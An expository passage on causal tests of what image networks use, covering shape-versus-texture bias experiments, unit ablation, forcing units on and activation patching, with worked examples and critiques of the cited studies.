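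Changing a unit's value can show whether a network uses that unit, even when more photographs can't. Suppose two units, p and q, both respond to airplanes and have the same value on every photograph. One network computes its score for "airfield" as 2p, another as 2q and a third as p + q, so all three always give the same score. But if someone sets p to zero and leaves q alone, the score drops to zero in the first network, stays the same in the second and halves in the third. Reading the weights would give the same answer in a classifier with six inputs, but a unit in a deep network affects the output through thousands of later units, so researchers usually have to make the change and run the rest of the network again.

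Researchers can change either the image or a unit inside the network. Changing the image requires no access to the network's internals, but it changes the activations of many units at once.

### Shape against texture

The best-known experiment of this kind tested whether networks recognise objects by their shape or their texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tried removing the texture. Convolutional networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but this may only have been because they had seen no such pictures in training. The researchers therefore combined photographs of objects with photographs of textures to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. All four networks in the study had classified every original photograph correctly.

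People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. Across nine experiments, 97 people completed 48,560 trials. If n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture, then

shape share = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

The shape share was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The group concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture. The network's design doesn't make this bias inevitable, since ResNet-50's shape share rose to 81% when the group trained it on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings.

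If the conclusion is right, many names for units are suspect. The photographs that most strongly activate a unit called "cat" show both a cat's outline and its fur, but the unit may respond only to the fur.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised several objections to the experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The "texture" taken from a photograph also included its colours and small pieces of shape, such as parts of an outline. The program spread this texture over the whole picture, including the background, so more of the image matched only the texture category. People chose their answers by clicking on icons of object silhouettes, which may have prompted them to look for shapes.

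They also objected to forcing a choice between shape and texture, because the cue a network follows when the two conflict need not be the one it depends on. Suppose a network gives each category 3 points if its texture is present and 2 if its shape is. A cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so texture wins every conflict and the shape share is 0%. But either cue alone is enough for this network to classify an ordinary photograph of a cat, since "cat" still leads by 2 points to 0 without the texture and by 3 to 0 without the shape.

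### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and to disrupt local shape, such as an ear or a wheel, they used a 6-by-6 grid. To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the photograph to grey. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs:

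| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP (trained on images with text) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

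By this test, the networks rely mainly on local shape. Training also matters a lot, since the two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design.

The group then tested networks on five datasets from each of three fields. Networks for everyday photographs lost the most accuracy when the researchers disrupted shape. Those for medical images depended more on colour, although this varied between datasets. Those for satellite images were the most sensitive to texture, perhaps because a field or a residential area has a typical pattern but no typical outline. A finding about photographs of cats may therefore not apply to a classifier of skin moles. However, a network trained on colour images may do badly on grey ones partly because they are unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues had the same difficulty with silhouettes.

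A more serious problem with the comparison between shape and texture is that the experiment may have removed more local shape than texture, which could explain why the network lost more accuracy without local shape. When Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue their changes removed, shuffling a 6-by-6 grid reduced their shape measure to 18% of its original value, while a filter with nearly the same settings as the one in the experiment left the texture measure at 52%.

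### Replies to both experiments

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the comparison fair. They describe every image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculate how well these separate the categories:

J = spread between categories / spread within categories

The damage done by a change to the images is then

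SDI = 1 − J_changed / J_original

The researchers blurred photographs to suppress texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. They compared the two at equal values of a "semantic degradation index" (SDI). If J is 3 for the original photographs and 1.5 after blurring, the SDI is 0.5. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, so by this test they rely more on texture than on shape.

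This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, but matching the damage may not be the reason. Jiang and colleagues also changed the images differently, using warping instead of shuffling and an ordinary blur instead of an edge-preserving filter. Blur also damages shape. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, it left 66% of the shape measure, while the edge-preserving filter left 80%. The SDI is also a named feature itself, and equal values mean equal damage only to the hand-designed measurements, which a network may not depend on in the same way.

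The earlier measures may also not measure what their names suggest. When Jiang and colleagues shifted photographs sideways by five pixels, which leaves every object intact, the "shape" measures fell substantially. Those measures compare edges at fixed positions, so they partly measure alignment.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticised the conflicting images themselves. They asked 88 people to name the shape or texture in a sample of the images. Agreement on the texture was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The results also depend on which categories a classifier can choose from. With all their categories available, convolutional networks classified 4% of the images by shape and 21% by texture, so shape made up 16% of the two combined. With only a few categories available, the figures were 20%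 and 30%, and the shape share was 40%.

They built a cleaner set of 6,000 images from 20 categories, ten recognisable by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries. People's agreement on texture rose to 0.80. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the conflicting ones. The value near 0.5 may partly reflect how they chose the categories and images, which was to make both cues about equally recognisable to networks as well as people.

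The same kind of network appears to rely on texture, on local shape or on neither, depending on how researchers change the images. Researchers assume that each change removes or replaces only one property, but none of the changes fully achieves this. It was similarly unclear what survived the shuffling in the scans used to test radiomic features. The evidence that training can greatly change a network's reliance on a cue is stronger, because it comes from comparing networks of the same design on the same altered images.

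### Removing units

Changing a unit directly avoids some of these problems, because the image and all earlier units in the network stay the same. People make this kind of change when they correct a concept in a concept bottleneck model.

The simplest change is ablation, which removes a unit by setting its output to zero and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Bau and colleagues did this for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier. For each kind of scene, they ranked the units by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one alone. The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

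They then removed units in groups and tested how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would give 50%:

| Units left in the layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define three measures for experiments like this. Let M be a measure of how well the network does something. A group of units is necessary if M drops when researchers remove it, and sufficient if M survives when they remove everything else:

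necessity = 1 − M(without the group) / M(original)

sufficiency = M(with only the group) / M(original)

Causal specificity measures whether the group matters for this behaviour in particular:

causal specificity = effect on this behaviour / total effect on this and other behaviours

"Effect" here means the size of the change in M. (The specificity of a feature, as defined at the start, concerns what makes its value vary. Causal specificity concerns what its value affects.)

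For M, we can use accuracy minus the 50% expected from guessing. The original network then scores 31.4 points on ski resorts. Without the top 20 units it scores 3.5, so their necessity is 0.89. With only those units it scores 27.7, so their sufficiency is 0.88. If M were plain accuracy, the necessity would be just 0.34, even though removing the units leaves the network close to guessing.

Causal specificity depends on which other behaviours are included in the comparison. If removing a group lowers the score on ski resorts by 28 points and on each of two other scenes by 1 point, its causal specificity is 28/30, or 0.93. If the comparison includes all 364 other scenes and the score on each falls by 1 point, it is 28/392, or 0.07. A low value doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong, since a network can reasonably use a snow detector for glaciers too.

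None of the three measures tests whether the unit's name is correct. If the "snow" unit actually responds to any large white area, removing it would impair recognition of ski resorts just as much. Ablation therefore has to be combined with tests of what activates the unit.

*Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the part of an image that a unit responds to. A program fills a region with random noise and checks whether the unit switches off, then fills everything else with noise and checks whether the region alone still switches the unit on. A person looks at such regions from several images and names what they have in common. This rules out things elsewhere in the picture, but it can't separate a beak from the beak's colour and texture, because the same region contains all of them.

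### What removal misses

Removing one unit at a time can miss units that duplicate each other. Suppose a network outputs "airfield" when the sum of units p and q is above 0.5, and both units are 1 on photographs of airplanes. Removing either unit leaves the sum at 1, so each has a necessity of zero. With both removed, the network never outputs "airfield". Barez and colleagues give such redundant pathways as one reason strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve.

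Bau and colleagues ranked units by their individual effects, so they could have overlooked pairs like this. They probably missed little for ski resorts, since removing the 492 lowest-ranked units together lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points.

A test of sufficiency has the opposite weakness, because it can miss units that the network needs. If the network answers "airfield" only when p + q is above 1.5, neither unit is sufficient alone, but removing either one stops the network from ever giving that answer.

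Removal also has partial effects that are hard to interpret. *GAN Dissection* (2018) removed units from networks that generate images. In pictures of conference rooms, removing 20 units associated with tables or chairs made these objects smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. The paper suggests that chairs are part of what defines a conference room for the network. But the result would be the same if other units helped to draw the chairs.

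If a unit normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero removes information about the image but also gives later layers an input they never received in training. Researchers often set the unit to its average value instead.

### Forcing units on

Researchers can also force a unit to a high value. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues found the 20 units most closely associated with doors and switched them on at chosen positions. A door usually appeared on a building, in a size and style that suited it, but almost never on a tree or in the sky. The units therefore help cause doors, but the result also depends on what the rest of the network is drawing there.

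Researchers can test a unit thought to detect snow by setting the unit to a high value while the classifier processes a photograph of a beach, then checking whether the score for "ski resort" rises. If it does, the output can depend on the unit. This doesn't show that the output depends on the unit for ordinary photographs, where the unit might never reach such a high value or another unit might always cancel its effect.

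### Swapping values between images

Swapping, also called activation patching, uses a value that the unit really takes on some image. Suppose a mole classifier has a unit named "border". The test has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on a smooth mole. The unit is 1 and the probability of "malignant" is 0.2.
2. Run it on a ragged mole. The unit is 8 and the probability is 0.8.
3. Run it on the smooth mole again, but change the unit from 1 to 8 and let the later layers continue from there.
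4. Compare the new probability with the first two.

If the new probability is 0.5, the swap has recovered half of the difference:

(0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5

A result near 1 suggests the unit carries most of what distinguishes the two images, and a result near 0 suggests it has little effect by itself. The two moles should otherwise be as similar as possible. If the ragged mole is also larger, and the unit partly measures size, the swap transfers size as well as raggedness.

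Although 8 is a natural value for the unit, it may not occur naturally together with the smooth mole's other values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the values of two units on natural images fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one image lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first unit's value from the first image and the second unit's value from the second gives (r, r). This point is r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Every such swap is certain to stay within the natural values only if they fill a rectangle with its sides along the two units' axes.

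An unnatural combination is often harmless because later layers ignore the difference. But it can also set off a calculation that no natural image would. Suppose that on every real photograph, the border unit exceeds the size unit by at most 2, and the classifier computes

score = size + 10 × max(0, border − size − 2)

It calls a mole malignant if the score is above 5. On real photographs the second term is always zero, so only size matters. Now swap the border value of a large ragged mole into a small smooth one:

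| | Size | Border | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small smooth mole | 2 | 1 | 2 | Benign |
| Large ragged mole | 7 | 8 | 7 | Malignant |
| Small mole with the ragged mole's border value | 2 | 8 | 42 | Malignant |

The swap changes the classifier's output exactly as it would if the classifier used borders. A researcher would conclude that it uses them, although the border unit doesn't affect the classification of any real photograph.

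In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily this can happen by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't affect the models' normal answers. Liu and Chen then made 1.4 million changes to the models' internal activity and checked which of the successful ones worked only because of a planted pathway.

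Methods that search for an effective swap were especially vulnerable. One of them learns which direction of activity to swap so that the answer changes as predicted. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly from the more easily detectable kinds of planted pathway. The search selects any direction that changes the answer, so it finds these pathways if they exist.

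On the same task, two common measures of how far the swapped activity was from natural activity did worse than guessing at picking out the false successes. A better check is to hold every later unit within the range it has on natural inputs and see whether the effect disappears. In the mole example, the second term would stay at zero and the score would return to 2. The check worked well when the planted pathway pushed later units outside their usual ranges, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 1.00. When each unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the area fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

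The problem was mostly rare in the original models, which had no planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful changes depended on later units leaving their usual ranges, but the share was about 30% for one kind of restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B. These are language models, so the percentages may not carry over to image classifiers. Grant's proof, however, applies to any network.

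### Properties that a network encodes but may not use

Swapping can also test the opposite possibility, that a network contains the right information but doesn't use it. Researchers often conclude that a layer encodes a property because they can predict it from the layer's activity. As Barez and colleagues point out, this shows only that the information is recoverable.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) applied this distinction to the mistakes of three models that answer questions about pictures. The main test asks whether a given object is present, so the correct answer is "yes" or "no". Zhang sorts the mistakes into three types:

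- **Perception failure.** The right answer doesn't appear in the middle layers.
- **Encoded but disconnected.** The right answer appears in the middle layers, but the model gives the other one.
- **Prior override.** The model gives the answer that it tends to favour anyway, whatever the middle layers contain.

Zhang read the middle layers by feeding their activity directly into each model's final output stage. The right answer ranked first in at least one middle layer for 74.5% of LLaVA's mistakes, 91.0% of Qwen's and 68.5% of InternVL3's.

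Zhang then took questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the activity at one position in a layer with activity from a question it had answered correctly. This corrected the answer in 0 of 50 cases for LLaVA, 0 of 44 for Qwen and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL3. Swapping the output of single attention heads (smaller components within a layer) corrected no answers for Qwen in a reported 12,600 attempts. Both figures for Qwen's heads are uncertain, because the numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs in the paper multiply to 100,800, and an appendix mentions one correction. Zhang concludes that the middle layers encode the answer but that the final decision doesn't depend on it.

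The choice of pairs greatly weakens this conclusion. Zhang used only pairs of questions with different correct answers. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and the model wrongly answers "no". The replacement activity then comes from a question that the model correctly answered "no". If the layer controls the answer, the swap should produce another "no", which counts as a failure to correct the mistake. Even the last layer's activity at the final position, which completely determines the answer, would score zero on this test. Zhang chose such pairs to prevent the swap from simply transferring the other question's answer, but we would expect a layer that the model uses to have that effect.

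The one exception was swapping a head in InternVL3, which corrected 13 of 50 mistakes in one sample and 16 of 50 in a second. In the second sample, random noise of the same size corrected 7, setting the head to zero corrected 5, and changing a different head in the same layer corrected none. The head clearly affects the output, but part of the effect may come from disturbing the head and not from the information in the replacement. Noise also corrected some mistakes, and the difference between the swap and noise was only borderline significant (p = 0.056).

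The evidence that the middle layers encode the right answer is also doubtful. The middle layers gave the correct "yes" 95 to 100% of the time when the models wrongly output "no", but gave the correct "no" less than 5% of the time when the models wrongly output "yes". Middle layers that gave "yes" for every picture would show the same pattern without encoding anything about the object.

An attempt to repair LLaVA's mistakes fits this explanation. Zhang added the middle layer's answer to the final one, which corrected 122 of 142 "disconnected" mistakes and none of the 51 "prior override" ones. A constant push towards "yes" would produce the same pattern, because it would correct wrong "no" answers and leave wrong "yes" answers unchanged. Zhang reports that applying one such repair to every question doesn't raise overall accuracy.

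Two further tests would help. First, Zhang could take the replacement activity from questions with the same correct answer as the failed one. Replacing the activity in a layer that controls the answer would then correct the mistake. The second test would check whether the middle layers ever produce "no" for pictures where the object is absent and the model correctly says so.
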